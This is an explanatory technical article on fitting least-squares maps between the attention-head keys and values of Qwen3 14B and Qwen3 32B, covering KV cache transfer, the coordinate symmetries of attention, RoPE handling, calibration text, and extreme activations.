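# Mapping attention heads between two sizes of a language model by least squares

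## What is being mapped: attention heads in two sizes of one model

Developers usually release large language models in families of several networks, which differ in size but share one design and are trained on much the same text. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has six ordinary members with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Two members of a family do similar work on the same document, but the numbers inside them do not correspond directly, because one network has more layers and the coordinates of a vector in one have no ready counterpart in the other.

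Attention heads are the units of a language model that move information from one word to another. To fit a linear map between the heads of two models, a researcher runs the same text through both and records the vectors that their heads compute. The researcher then fits a matrix that turns one model's vectors into predictions of the other's. Least squares, the method behind ordinary regression, gives the matrix with the smallest squared error in a single step of algebra, with no training run.

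The main study at the level of single heads is NVIDIA's *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026), which fitted such maps for six pairs of models from three families. The example from here on is its best pair, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B (14 and 32 billion parameters). The 14B is the source model, whose activations go into the map, and the 32B is the target model, whose activations the map predicts. Activations are anything a network computes while it processes an input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training.

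### One attention head, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds it back in. In Qwen3 14B, the hidden state has 5,120 numbers (Ormerod, 2026, *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). Each layer has two parts, a feed-forward network that processes each token separately and attention, which is the only part that moves information between tokens. Attention consists of many heads that work in parallel.

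Take one head and one token, number $t$. The layer first rescales the hidden state to a standard size; call the result $x_t$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices, each of them 5,120 by 128 in the 14B:

$$q_t = x_t W_Q, \qquad k_t = x_t W_K, \qquad v_t = x_t W_V$$

The products are the query, the key and the value, each a vector of 128 numbers. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of earlier token is relevant at this point in the text, the key is what later queries are compared with, and the value is the content the head passes on.

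Models differ in small ways at this step. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) records that Qwen3 drops the constant offsets that Qwen2 added to the three products and introduces QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys to keep training stable. A Qwen3 value is therefore an exactly linear function of $x_t$, while a key is not quite linear because it is rescaled. Qwen3 also rotates queries and keys, but not values, by an angle that depends on the token's position, using rotary position embedding (RoPE). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an unrelated model that also applies three linear projections and then normalises only the queries and keys.

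The head then scores every token $j$ up to and including $t$ by the dot product of the query with that token's key, and it turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{128}}, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{ti}}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. In a text of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by $\sqrt{128}$ only keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors.

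What remains is a weighted sum and one more matrix. The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ turns the resulting 128 numbers back into 5,120, which the layer adds to the hidden state together with the contributions of all the other heads:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \text{contribution to the hidden state} = o_t W_O$$

Keys affect a head's output only through their dot products with queries, while values go directly into the weighted sum. Errors of the same size in a key and a value can therefore change the output by quite different amounts.

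### Shared keys and values, and the cache

In the original design, every head had its own query, key and value. Most current models share keys and values between heads. In grouped-query attention, a layer has $n_h$ query heads and a smaller number $n_{kv}$ of key-value heads, and each key-value head serves $n_h / n_{kv}$ query heads (*Retrieval from Within*, 2026). *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, dates this scheme to 2023 and multi-query attention, the extreme case with one key-value head for the whole layer, to 2019.

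The running example has the following architecture. The layer and head counts come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, and the head dimension (the length of a key or value vector) comes from Heo and colleagues.

| | Qwen3 14B (source) | Qwen3 32B (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 40 | 64 |
| Query heads per layer | 40 | 64 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 | 8 |
| Query heads per key-value head | 5 | 8 |
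| Head dimension | 128 | 128 |
| Key-value heads in the whole model | 320 | 512 |

Each model happens to have as many query heads per layer as it has layers. Both models have 8 key-value heads per layer, and each key or value has 128 dimensions. Heo and colleagues call such a pair "matched KV". All six of their pairs have these same numbers of heads and dimensions, so their results don't show how well the method would work on a pair with different shapes.

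Attention heads share keys and values to save memory. A model generates one token at a time, and generating each one requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These don't change once computed, because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones. Serving software therefore stores them in the KV cache. The first pass over a prompt, which fills the cache before the model generates anything, is called the prefill.

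Qwen3 32B caches 64 × 8 × 2 vectors of 128 numbers for each token, or 131,072 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 32,768 tokens takes up about 8.6 gigabytes. It would be eight times as large if each of the 64 query heads had its own key and value.

All three families in the main study use full attention, so every layer can draw on every earlier token. Arcee's recent Trinity models instead alternate three layers that attend only to a nearby window of text with one layer that attends to all earlier tokens. Heo and colleagues place such designs outside the scope of their method.

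### What two sizes of a family share

The most basic thing models in a family share is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Both Qwen3 models use the same vocabulary of 151,669 entries, so they split a document into the same sequence of tokens. This makes it simple to pair their activations by position, matching token 500 in the source with token 500 in the target.

They also share a design and much of their training data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes one pretraining corpus of about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, and three pretraining stages for all sizes: general text, then a mixture with more science and code, then long documents.

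The 32B model has 24 more layers than the 14B, so no layer in one automatically corresponds to a layer in the other. Models of different sizes often also differ in width, the length of the hidden state. Qwen's published configuration file for the 8B model gives a width of 4,096 numbers, compared with 5,120 in the 14B. The 14B and 32B are probably equally wide, since a third-party model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has the layer and head counts of Qwen3 32B and a hidden state of 5,120 numbers.

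Training recipes can also differ between sizes, as they do in the running example. After pretraining, Qwen's developers used distillation to train the smaller models, up to and including the 14B. Each small model learned first from answers that larger models had written, and then by matching a larger model's probabilities for the next token. The teacher in that second phase was either Qwen3 32B or the family's 235-billion-parameter flagship. Heo and colleagues used the post-trained versions of both models, so their source may well have been distilled from their target. That could make the pair more alike than two sizes that share only pretraining. However, this kind of distillation matches final predictions and doesn't directly train keys or values to match, so how much it contributes to the fit is unknown. The Llama 3.1 pair in the same study consists of base models, which have had no post-training.

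### Three kinds of head activation

"Head activations" can mean three different things, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others for free.

The main study maps keys and values, which are the contents of the KV cache. In a matched-KV pair, they have the same shapes in both models. Each model has 8 key-value heads per layer, so the map has to handle a difference in depth but not in the number of heads.

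Head outputs, the weighted sums $o_t$, are computed later and combine information from many tokens. Each query head produces its own output. The 14B has 40 query heads per layer and the 32B has 64, so a layer's outputs total 5,120 numbers in the 14B and 8,192 in the 32B. Heo and colleagues compute head outputs from the mapped keys and values rather than mapping them directly, then compare them with the true outputs to check whether the map has preserved what matters.

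The two models also have different numbers of query heads. The cache doesn't store queries, because the target model computes a new query for each token it generates, so transferring only the cache doesn't require mapping them.

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on query, key and value vectors within single models. It used ordinary least squares to predict one head's vectors from those of other heads in the same network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five best predictors together explained an average of 76% of the variance in a head's keys. This is substantial redundancy, but mapping heads between two models is a broader problem. Two heads in one layer compute their vectors from the same hidden state, so they can predict each other to the extent that their matrices pick out overlapping parts of it. Heads in different models work from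 different hidden states, produced by separate training runs.

The hidden state itself is a fourth object, and most of the other research on linear maps between models concerns it. Here too the results need not agree. Suppose that some matrix $M$ turned every hidden state of the source exactly into that of the target. Leaving the normalisation steps aside, the target's key would then be

$$k^{\text{target}} = h^{\text{source}} M\, W_K^{\text{target}}$$

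which is a linear function of the source's hidden state. A map between heads does not get to use that hidden state, though. It receives the source's key, 128 numbers computed from 5,120, and whatever the source's key matrix discarded is gone. So two models could have perfectly aligned hidden states and poorly aligned heads. In the other direction, all the keys of a layer together hold 1,024 numbers, and a good fit on those leaves much of the hidden state untested.

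### The map itself

For a single pair of key-value heads the map has the form

$$\hat{k}^{\text{target}} = k^{\text{source}}\, W + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers and $b$ is a vector of 128, the offset. Values get a matrix and an offset of their own. Strictly speaking, a map that consists of the matrix alone is linear, and one that adds an offset is affine. The offset lets the two sets of vectors have different averages. Papers on the subject, including the main one, tend to say "linear" for both, and the looser usage is harmless as long as the reader knows the offset is there.

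Each token of the text supplies one example, which pairs the source's vector for that token with the target's. In the exploratory part of their study, Heo and colleagues fitted a separate regression for every combination of source layer, target layer and head. For Qwen3 14B to 32B, that comes to 40 × 64 × 8, or 20,480 regressions for the values, and twice as many for the keys, which they fitted once with the RoPE rotation and once without it. Their final version has only one map for the keys and one for the values of each of the target's 512 key-value heads, and each map uses all the heads of several source layers.

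The matrix is the same for every token and every text. It can rotate, stretch, mix and drop directions, but it cannot carry out a new computation, such as checking whether two conditions hold together. If a fixed matrix predicts the target's vectors well, the source's vectors already contained the information in a form that needed only a change of coordinates. Even very similar models need some such change, because training does not determine which coordinates a head uses.

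### Why anyone fits such maps

One motive is to avoid repeating work. Companies that serve language models often switch between sizes in the middle of a task, using a small model for the easy parts and a large one for the hard parts. At each switch, the incoming model has to prefill the entire conversation again, which took Qwen3 32B about seven seconds for 32,768 tokens on the eight-GPU machine that Heo and colleagues used. Earlier methods for reusing another model's work mostly needed either a trained neural network as a converter or two models of identical architecture. A fitted matrix is far simpler. On the best pair, the 32B model kept 97.6% of its usual accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, when it worked from the 14B model's converted keys and values.

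The other motive is scientific. Researchers who study the insides of language models would like to know whether two models represent the same things, and in particular whether a finding about a small model holds for a larger one. Many such findings take the form of directions in the space of activations:

- A probe is a direction used to read off whether a concept is present, for instance whether a sentence is in French. The researcher takes the dot product of the activation with the direction and looks at its size.
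- A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to an activation while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction in the set stands for one recognisable feature of the text.

All of these are specific to the model where they were found, and usually to the layer. A linear map is one way to transfer them to another model, and whether the transfer works is evidence about what the two models have in common.

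The two motives call for different standards of proof. An engineer who wants to skip the prefill needs the target model to keep giving good answers, and does not much care why the map works. Someone who claims that two models share features has to rule out simpler explanations, starting with the fact that both models were processing the same words.

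## What must hold for a linear map between heads to be meaningful

Least squares returns a matrix for any two tables of numbers, related or not. For the matrix to show something about two models, four things have to be true. The activations from both models must come from the same tokens. The comparison must not depend on coordinates that training left arbitrary. Both models must use the same features linearly. The relation must be the same on new text as on the calibration text, which the researcher runs through both models to fit the map.

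### The tokens line up

The two Qwen3 models share a tokenizer, so their tokens line up. If the tokenizers differed, one model might split a word into two tokens and the other into three, and every row of the regression after that would pair vectors for different tokens. The regression would still run, and its R², the share of the target's variance that the map predicts, would probably stay above zero because neighbouring tokens share much of their context. Misaligned data can therefore look like a weak relation between the models. Even with a shared tokenizer, the rows are off by one if only one model receives a start-of-text marker.

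Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, make a shared tokenizer part of their hypothesis about when linear maps exist. Their reason is that a tokenizer determines what units a model learns from, so two models with different tokenizers have in a sense trained on different data.

### The coordinates inside a head are arbitrary

Take one head's value matrix $W_V$ and its output matrix $W_O$, choose any invertible matrix $M$ of 128 by 128 numbers, and make the replacements

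$$W_V' = W_V M, \qquad W_O' = M^{-1} W_O$$

Every value $v$ becomes $vM$. The attention weights come from queries and keys, so they stay as they were, and the weighted sum $o$ becomes $oM$. The head then contributes

$$o' W_O' = o M M^{-1} W_O = o W_O$$

to the hidden state, exactly as before. The model gives the same output on every text, yet all the values in its cache have changed. Values in two models can therefore only be compared up to an invertible matrix. Where several query heads share one value, as in Qwen3, their output matrices must all absorb the same $M^{-1}$.

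The order of the heads is arbitrary too, so a source head and a target head with the same number need not correspond. Heo and colleagues paired heads by number in their exploratory regressions, but their final maps avoid the problem by letting each target head use all the heads of the chosen source layers.

Keys have less freedom. They affect the output only through dot products with queries, so without position encoding one could replace $W_Q$ by $W_Q N$ and $W_K$ by $W_K (N^{-1})^\top$, for any invertible $N$, and every score would stay the same. RoPE gets in the way. It treats the 128 coordinates as 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Apart from the constant divisor, the score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $j$ is then $q_t R_{t-j} k_j^\top$, where $R_{t-j}$ is the rotation for the distance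 between them. After the replacement it would be

$$q_t\, N R_{t-j} N^{-1} k_j^\top$$

This equals the original score at every distance only if $N$ commutes with all the rotations, meaning $NR = RN$. Such matrices rotate and rescale each pair separately, so they have two free parameters per pair, or 128 in total, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, derives this count and shows that grouped-query attention allows one such matrix per key-value head.

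Qwen3 restricts its keys further with QK-norm, which it applies before the rotation. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) is

$$\hat{k} = \frac{k \odot \gamma}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{128}\sum_i k_i^2}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\gamma$ holds 128 learned gains, which all the heads of a layer usually share. Multiplying $W_K$ by a constant now has no effect, since the denominator grows by the same factor. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the denominator by a different factor for each token, and no fixed change to the query matrix can undo that. This leaves rotations within a pair, and those work only if the pair's two coordinates have equal gains, in the queries as well as the keys. Where the gains differ and stay fixed, a pair can do no more than flip its sign. A layer can still move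 scale from its key gains to its query gains, but then it does so in all its heads at once.

| Vectors | Changes that leave the output the same | Free numbers per key-value head |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Any invertible matrix | 16,384 |
| Keys with RoPE | Rotating and rescaling each of 64 pairs | 128 |
| Keys with RoPE and QK-norm, gains fixed and unequal | Flipping the sign of a pair | 0 |

Llama models do without QK-norm, as the comparison in *The novelty exposed* records, so their keys belong in the middle row.

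Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that if two attention layers with RoPE compute the same function, their weights differ only in the ways on this list and in the order of the heads, except in special cases. The proof covers layers without QK-norm in which every head has its own keys and values.

Their experiments also suggest that separate training runs end up with different coordinates. They took small six-layer networks, reset the first attention layer and retrained it from different random starts with everything else frozen. They then blended the weights of pairs of these networks and measured how much the loss rose. When they only matched the order of the heads, 62 to 91% of the rise remained, depending on the dataset and the position encoding. Aligning the coordinates within each head as well reduced this to 7 to 12%.

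For keys, a fitted matrix can do far more than change coordinates, since it has 16,384 free entries and the architecture leaves at most 128 undetermined. If it moves content from the source's fifth pair to the target's ninth, the two heads will treat that content differently as the distance between tokens grows, because those pairs rotate at different speeds. A good fit therefore shows that the information is present in the source's keys, but not that the two heads match tokens in the same way.

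### What this does to R²

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the tables of source and target vectors, with one row per token and the averages subtracted, and let $W$ be the ordinary least squares solution. If an invertible matrix $M$ changes the source's coordinates, $X$ becomes $XM$ and the best matrix becomes $M^{-1}W$. The predictions are still $XMM^{-1}W = XW$, so R² doesn't change.

Now change the target's coordinates, so that $Y$ becomes $YC$. The best matrix is $WC$, and the errors $E = Y - XW$ become $EC$. Writing $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ for the sum of all squared entries,

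$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert EC \rVert^2}{\lVert YC \rVert^2}$$

If $C$ is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), both sums stay the same. Other matrices give some directions more weight than others. Suppose a target head has two value coordinates with equal variance, and a map predicts 90% of the variance in one and 10% in the other, so R² is 0.50. If the value matrix makes the well-predicted coordinate ten times larger and the output matrix divides it by ten, R² rises to 0.89. Doing this to the poorly predicted coordinate instead lowers R² to 0.11. The target model behaves identically in all three cases, and the map carries the same information. Averaging a separate R² for each coordinate would cancel the effect of scale, but the result would then depend on rotations.

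This makes it risky to compare R² between different heads, or between keys and values. Heo and colleagues found that R² was typically about 0.2 higher for keys than for values. Some of that gap could come from the coordinates, but R² alone doesn't show how much.

The problem is probably smaller in practice than the algebra allows. Most training recipes penalise large weights, and the combined size of $W_V M$ and $M^{-1} W_O$ is smallest when the two matrices share the scale evenly in every direction. The only freedom left is then rotation and reflection, which do not change R². We would need to check whether Qwen3's weights are close to that balance. Morrow trained a small model on Shakespeare and found that AdamW, a widely used optimiser, moves query and key weights along directions that have no first-order effect on the attention scores.

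It is safer to measure errors by their effect on the head's output or attention scores. For values, this means multiplying the error by the target's $W_O$, which cancels any change of coordinates. For keys, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) proposes a distance based on the average squared change in attention scores when one key replaces another. A change of coordinates leaves attention scores the same but generally alters the cosine similarity between two keys. As the paper points out, a rule that drops keys from the cache based on their cosine similarity can therefore drop different keys in two models that compute the same function.

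Ridge regression, which Heo and colleagues used for their final maps, penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it also loses the invariance on the source side. If one source coordinate becomes 100 times smaller, its weights must be 100 times larger to give the same predictions. The penalty on them then grows 10,000-fold, so ridge makes less use of that coordinate. With their settings, a penalty strength of 0.01 and about 128,000 tokens, this hardly matters, because the penalty halves a prediction only along directions whose variance is around 0.00000008.

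### The two models use shared features linearly

Even with aligned tokens and a sensible measure of error, we need a reason to expect a linear map to exist. Bello and colleagues offer one in their Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis. They propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, then for some layer in each, a matrix and an offset approximately turn the source model's hidden state into the target's. The hypothesis is about hidden states and does not cover individual heads.

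The argument starts from a list of features of text, such as "this passage is in French". At each token, a vector $c$ records how strongly each feature is active, and most of its entries are zero. Every feature also has a direction in a common space of $D$ dimensions, and the matrix $W_U$ holds these directions as its rows. Adding them up in proportion to their strengths gives a common vector $u = W_U^\top c$. (Vectors are columns here, as in the original paper.) Each model keeps only a projection of $u$ and adds an offset:

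$$h^S = P_S^\top u + b_S, \qquad h^T = P_T^\top u + b_T$$

Because both equations contain the same $u$, one can get from the source to the target by undoing the source's projection as far as possible and then applying the target's:

$$h^T = A h^S + p, \qquad A = P_T^\top (P_S^\top)^{\dagger}, \qquad p = b_T - A b_S$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which does the best it can to invert a matrix that loses dimensions.

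Bello and colleagues write this last step as an equality, but it is exact only under a further condition. The common space has more dimensions than either model, so the source's projection discards part of $u$. Let $\Pi_S$ be the matrix that keeps the rest. Substituting for $h^S$ gives

$$A h^S + p = P_T^\top \Pi_S u + b_T$$

which misses the target's state by $P_T^\top (I - \Pi_S) u$. The error vanishes only if the target makes no use of anything that the source discarded. A target with a wider hidden state than the source will generally use some of it. The hypothesis itself asks only for approximate equality, and Bello and colleagues acknowledge that recovering features from the source's hidden state may lose information.

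The derivation also fails if the source lacks a feature altogether. A larger model may well represent features that a smaller one never learned, and a linear map from the smaller model cannot produce them.

The derivation assumes that each feature is equally active in both models. If every feature had an independent direction, a matrix could correct for a target that always activates some feature twice as strongly. But researchers generally think that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be independent. For example, three features could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a two-dimensional space. The common vector is then (1, 1) when only the first two are active at strength 1, and also when only the third is. A target that doubles the third feature has the state (1, 1) in the first case and (2, 2) in the second. The source's state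 is the same in both cases, so no map, linear or not, can predict both target states correctly.

Features may also differ between layers, so Bello and colleagues mapped between layers at similar relative depths, where they expected similar features to be active.

### A single head sees only a small part of the hidden state

The argument's conditions are much harder to meet for heads, because a head's value matrix acts as a second projection after $P_S$. An exact map from one head to another requires the target head to use nothing outside the 128 directions that the source head keeps, and there is little reason to expect two separately trained heads to keep the same directions.

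Combining heads relaxes this condition. For Qwen3 14B and 32B, Heo and colleagues used all the heads of eight source layers, giving each map 8,192 inputs, more than the length of the hidden state. Their maps explained 56% of the variance in the target's keys and 32% in its values with a single source layer, and 79% and 65% with several. These maps test whether the source's cache as a whole contains what a target head stores, which is a weaker claim than that one source head corresponds to one target head.

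The rescaling of the hidden state at the start of each layer can also make the relation between heads nonlinear. Rotations and reflections commute with this rescaling, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves for a normalisation with a single gain. Most other matrices change the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so the rescaling differs from token to token. Even an exactly linear relation between hidden states would then give only an approximately linear one between values. For Qwen3's keys, QK-norm adds another factor that varies by token. These effects can't be large in this pair, given how well the maps predict its keys.

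### The relation is the same on other text

A regression fits any correlations in the calibration text, including ones that have nothing to do with how the models work. Suppose that the common vector has three linearly independent directions with equal variance, and that the source keeps the first and second while the target keeps the second and third. The formula for $A$ would predict the second direction perfectly and would not predict the third. But if the first and third have a correlation of 0.8 in the calibration text, least squares will use the first to predict the third and explain 64% of its variance. R² for the whole target is then 0.82, although the source does not contain the third direction. On other text, where that correlation is absent, the same matrix predicts the third direction worse than a constant guess would, and R² for the whole target drops to 0.18.

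A direction can also go almost unused in the calibration text. If that text contains no code, the regression has little data on directions that matter only for code, and ridge will set their weights close to zero. The target then loses those features when it processes code.

Bello and colleagues include this limit in their hypothesis, predicting a map only for text with the same coverage as the training data. They fitted their maps on ten million tokens of The Pile, a broad collection of text for training language models, and added chat transcripts for instruction-trained models. Heo and colleagues used a narrower sample of 500 passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

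For the 14B and 32B pair, a map fitted on that sample seems to work on more than web pages. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the 32B kept 95.6% of its usual accuracy when it used mapped keys and values. The Llama 3.1 pair kept only 18.2% on the same problems, against 94.4% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. A mismatch between the calibration text and the maths problems could explain the low GSM8K result, but so could the format of the test. A model has to write out several steps of reasoning to solve a GSM8K problem, and small errors can build up over those steps.

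## Collecting matched activations from both models

To collect data for the fit, a researcher runs the same passages through both models, saves the keys and values for every layer, head and token, and pairs them by passage and token position. Each token is one observation in the regression.

Heo and colleagues used 500 FineWeb-Edu passages of 1,024 tokens each, or 512,000 tokens. They kept every fourth token, which left about 128,000 observations for each target head. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026) adopted the same procedure for five model pairs in *CacheBridge*, a system for handing conversations from one model to another.

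At two bytes per number, the sampled keys and values of the 14B and 32B models take up about 55 gigabytes. Least squares needs only sums of products over the rows, so a researcher can add these up batch by batch and discard the activations. Heo and colleagues ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic but computed these sums in 32-bit, which reduces rounding error.

### Neighbouring tokens repeat each other

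These 128,000 observations hold less information than 128,000 unrelated tokens would, because adjacent tokens have almost the same context and their activations have much in common. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that a weighted sum of the hidden states at the 500 preceding tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

The overlap also extends beyond close neighbours. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar hidden states are at different distances in five models, including Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B. Total similarity grew with depth. Part of it remained when they shuffled the tokens' positions within each text, so that part must come from something the whole text shares, such as its topic. Both studies concern hidden states, but keys and values probably show much of the same dependence, since each head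 computes them from the hidden state.

Keeping every fourth token cuts the cost of the sums by a factor of four and loses little, but it does nothing about what a whole passage shares. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. When $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and two members of a group have correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

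independent observations. Here $n$ is 128,000 and $m$ is 256, the number of tokens kept per passage. A correlation of only 0.05 would reduce the sample to about 9,300. Regression weights lose precision in a similar way if both the inputs and the errors are correlated within passages.

This dependence doesn't bias the fit, but it makes many short extracts better than a few long ones for a fixed number of rows, as long as they still cover the context lengths of interest. To test the map on new data, a researcher should set aside whole passages, because randomly chosen tokens would be correlated with tokens from the same passages in the fitting data.

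### Taking the rotation out of the keys

The cache holds keys after RoPE has rotated them, so the same content looks different at different positions. Take one pair of coordinates $(a, b)$ that turns by an angle $\theta$ per token. At position $t$ it becomes

$$(a\cos t\theta - b\sin t\theta,\;\; a\sin t\theta + b\cos t\theta)$$

If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the pair (1, 0) stays (1, 0) at position 0, becomes (0, 1) at position 3 and becomes (−1, 0) at position 6.

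Now suppose the target holds the same content in a pair that turns by 10 degrees per token. At position 3 the source's pair has turned by 90 degrees and the target's by 30, so the map would have to turn the source's pair back by 60 degrees. At position 6 it would have to turn the pair back by 120 degrees, and no fixed matrix can do both. Without the rotations, both pairs are (1, 0) at every position, so the map has no rotation to correct.

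Heo and colleagues therefore removed the rotation from both models' keys before the fit. When they use the map, they undo the source's rotation, apply the matrix and offset, and then rotate the result by the target's angles:

$$\hat{k}^{\text{target}}_t = \left(k^{\text{source}}_t\, R_{\text{source}}(t)^{-1}\, W + b\right) R_{\text{target}}(t)$$

Undoing a rotation just means turning by the opposite angle, so it is cheap and loses no information. Values need none of this.

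Heo and colleagues tested this step by comparing three versions of the 14B-to-32B map. The table gives the 32B model's accuracy as a percentage. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, ARC-Challenge has hard science questions, and WinoGrande has sentences with an ambiguous reference to resolve.

| Treatment of keys | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
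| Un-rotate, map, re-rotate | 61.60 | 80.70 | 68.98 | 78.09 | 90.98 |
| Un-rotate and map, no final rotation | 44.97 | 75.39 | 56.59 | 25.79 | 4.17 |
| Fit and map rotated keys throughout | 61.09 | 80.73 | 68.59 | 77.70 | 90.98 |

Leaving out the final rotation reduces MMLU accuracy to roughly 25%, the same as guessing, and GSM8K accuracy to nearly zero. The target still rotates its queries, so every mapped key acts as if it were at position 0, and the attention scores no longer depend on how far back each token is. HellaSwag loses only about five points. The MMLU prompts contain five worked examples and the GSM8K prompts contain eight, which may make token order matter more. That can't be the whole explanation, since ARC-Challenge has no worked examples and loses almost 17 points.

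Keeping the rotation throughout makes almost no difference, which is surprising given the two-speed example. This is probably because the map has many inputs. Each head has one pair at each speed, and the map's eight source layers contain 64 heads. If both models use the same speeds, 64 source pairs turn exactly in step with any given target pair, and the map can use those. The slowest pairs also hardly turn in a short passage. In the original RoPE design, the slowest one turns by about 7 degrees over 1,024 tokens. But in the exploratory regressions, which used only one source head for each target head, removing the rotation generally improved the fit between corresponding layers.

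A map fitted to un-rotated keys should work outside the conditions of the fit. It can be applied at any position the target supports, whereas a map fitted to rotated keys depends on the 1,024 positions in the calibration passages. Un-rotated fitting can also handle two models that rotate their keys at different speeds.

The ablation doesn't test either advantage, because it uses short prompts and a single pair of models. Qu and colleagues tried a map of the same un-rotated design on the 14B and 32B models. On 64 HotpotQA questions, which require drawing on several documents, with 8,923 to 16,371 tokens of mapped text, the 32B scored 35.37 with the mapped cache and 58.37 with its own. On 64 short questions from a revised MMLU, it did better with the mapped cache than with its own. The two tasks differ in more than length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, but a map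 that can run at position 10,000 won't necessarily work well there.

### How much text, and what kind

Heo and colleagues varied the number of passages and measured the 32B's accuracy on HellaSwag:

| Passages | HellaSwag accuracy | Difference from 500 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.09 | −1.64 |
| 100 | 79.72 | −1.01 |
| 200 | 80.44 | −0.29 |
| 500 | 80.73 | – |
| 1,000 | 80.89 | +0.16 |

Fifty passages work surprisingly well, given that they provide only 12,800 rows to estimate 8,192 weights for each output. If the rows were independent and normally distributed, ordinary least squares would make about 2.8 times as much squared error on new tokens as the best possible linear map. With 500 passages, it would make only 7% more than the best map. The extra error from using only 50 passages lowers the HellaSwag score by less than two points, so HellaSwag is probably fairly insensitive to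 it, and other tasks may need more text.

Qu and colleagues varied the amount of text used to fit their own, smaller map between the same pair of models, and tested it on HellaSwag, GSM8K and two sets of questions about long documents. GSM8K was the most sensitive to the amount of fitting text.

The choice of text matters more than the amount. With Wikipedia in place of FineWeb-Edu, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 1.05 points. With CodeAlpaca, a collection of programming tasks and solutions, it fell by 5.24. Heo and colleagues repeated this comparison on seven benchmarks:

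| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | Wikipedia | CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.70 | 79.65 | 75.46 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 78.07 | 78.05 | 78.13 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 61.60 | 61.26 | 56.23 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 83.63 | 83.08 | 80.43 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.79 | 80.79 | 79.49 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 87.31 | 85.72 | 88.50 |
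| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 68.98 | 69.22 | 62.27 |
| Mean | 77.30 | 76.82 | 74.36 |

The map fitted on code does as well as the original on MMLU and slightly better on BoolQ, but loses 6.71 points on WinoGrande. Guessing scores 50% on WinoGrande, so the loss is about a third of the original map's margin over chance. The losses aren't obviously related to subject matter, since MMLU and ARC both test academic knowledge and, of the two, only the ARC score drops.

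The map was fitted on code but works this well on English questions, which is good evidence that much of the relation between the two caches holds across kinds of text. However, the seven benchmarks all compare the probabilities of given answers, and none requires the model to write out a solution, as GSM8K does. Heo and colleagues also point out that their test doesn't cover calibration text from a single field, such as medicine or law.

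### Tokens with extreme activations

A few tokens have hidden states far larger than the others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes how one layer's feed-forward network amplifies the first token's hidden state to hundreds or thousands of times the size of other tokens'. The excess is in a few of the hidden state's entries. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary token at the start of a text, and 99.93% of them produced such a spike in Qwen3 14B. The spike appears in the seventh of the model's 40 layers and lasts until the final layer. Full stops and line breaks can produce spikes too. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the spikes to a single entry in the input of one feed-forward network, and argues that an earlier explanation holds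 for only a few models.

First tokens can ruin a squared-error fit between hidden states. Suppose one token in 1,024 has a hidden state 1,000 times as long as the rest. Its squared length is a million times theirs, so it accounts for about 99.9% of the total variance. A map that only distinguished first tokens from the rest would have an R² of about 0.999. Anyone who maps hidden states should therefore leave these tokens out or rescale the vectors before the fit.

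Spikes in the hidden state affect keys and values less, because each layer rescales the hidden state before computing them. Sun and colleagues show that this rescaling turns a spiking token's hidden state into a vector of ordinary length, in which the few spiking entries dominate. That vector is nearly the same for every spiking token, so a head gives the first token almost the same key in any text.

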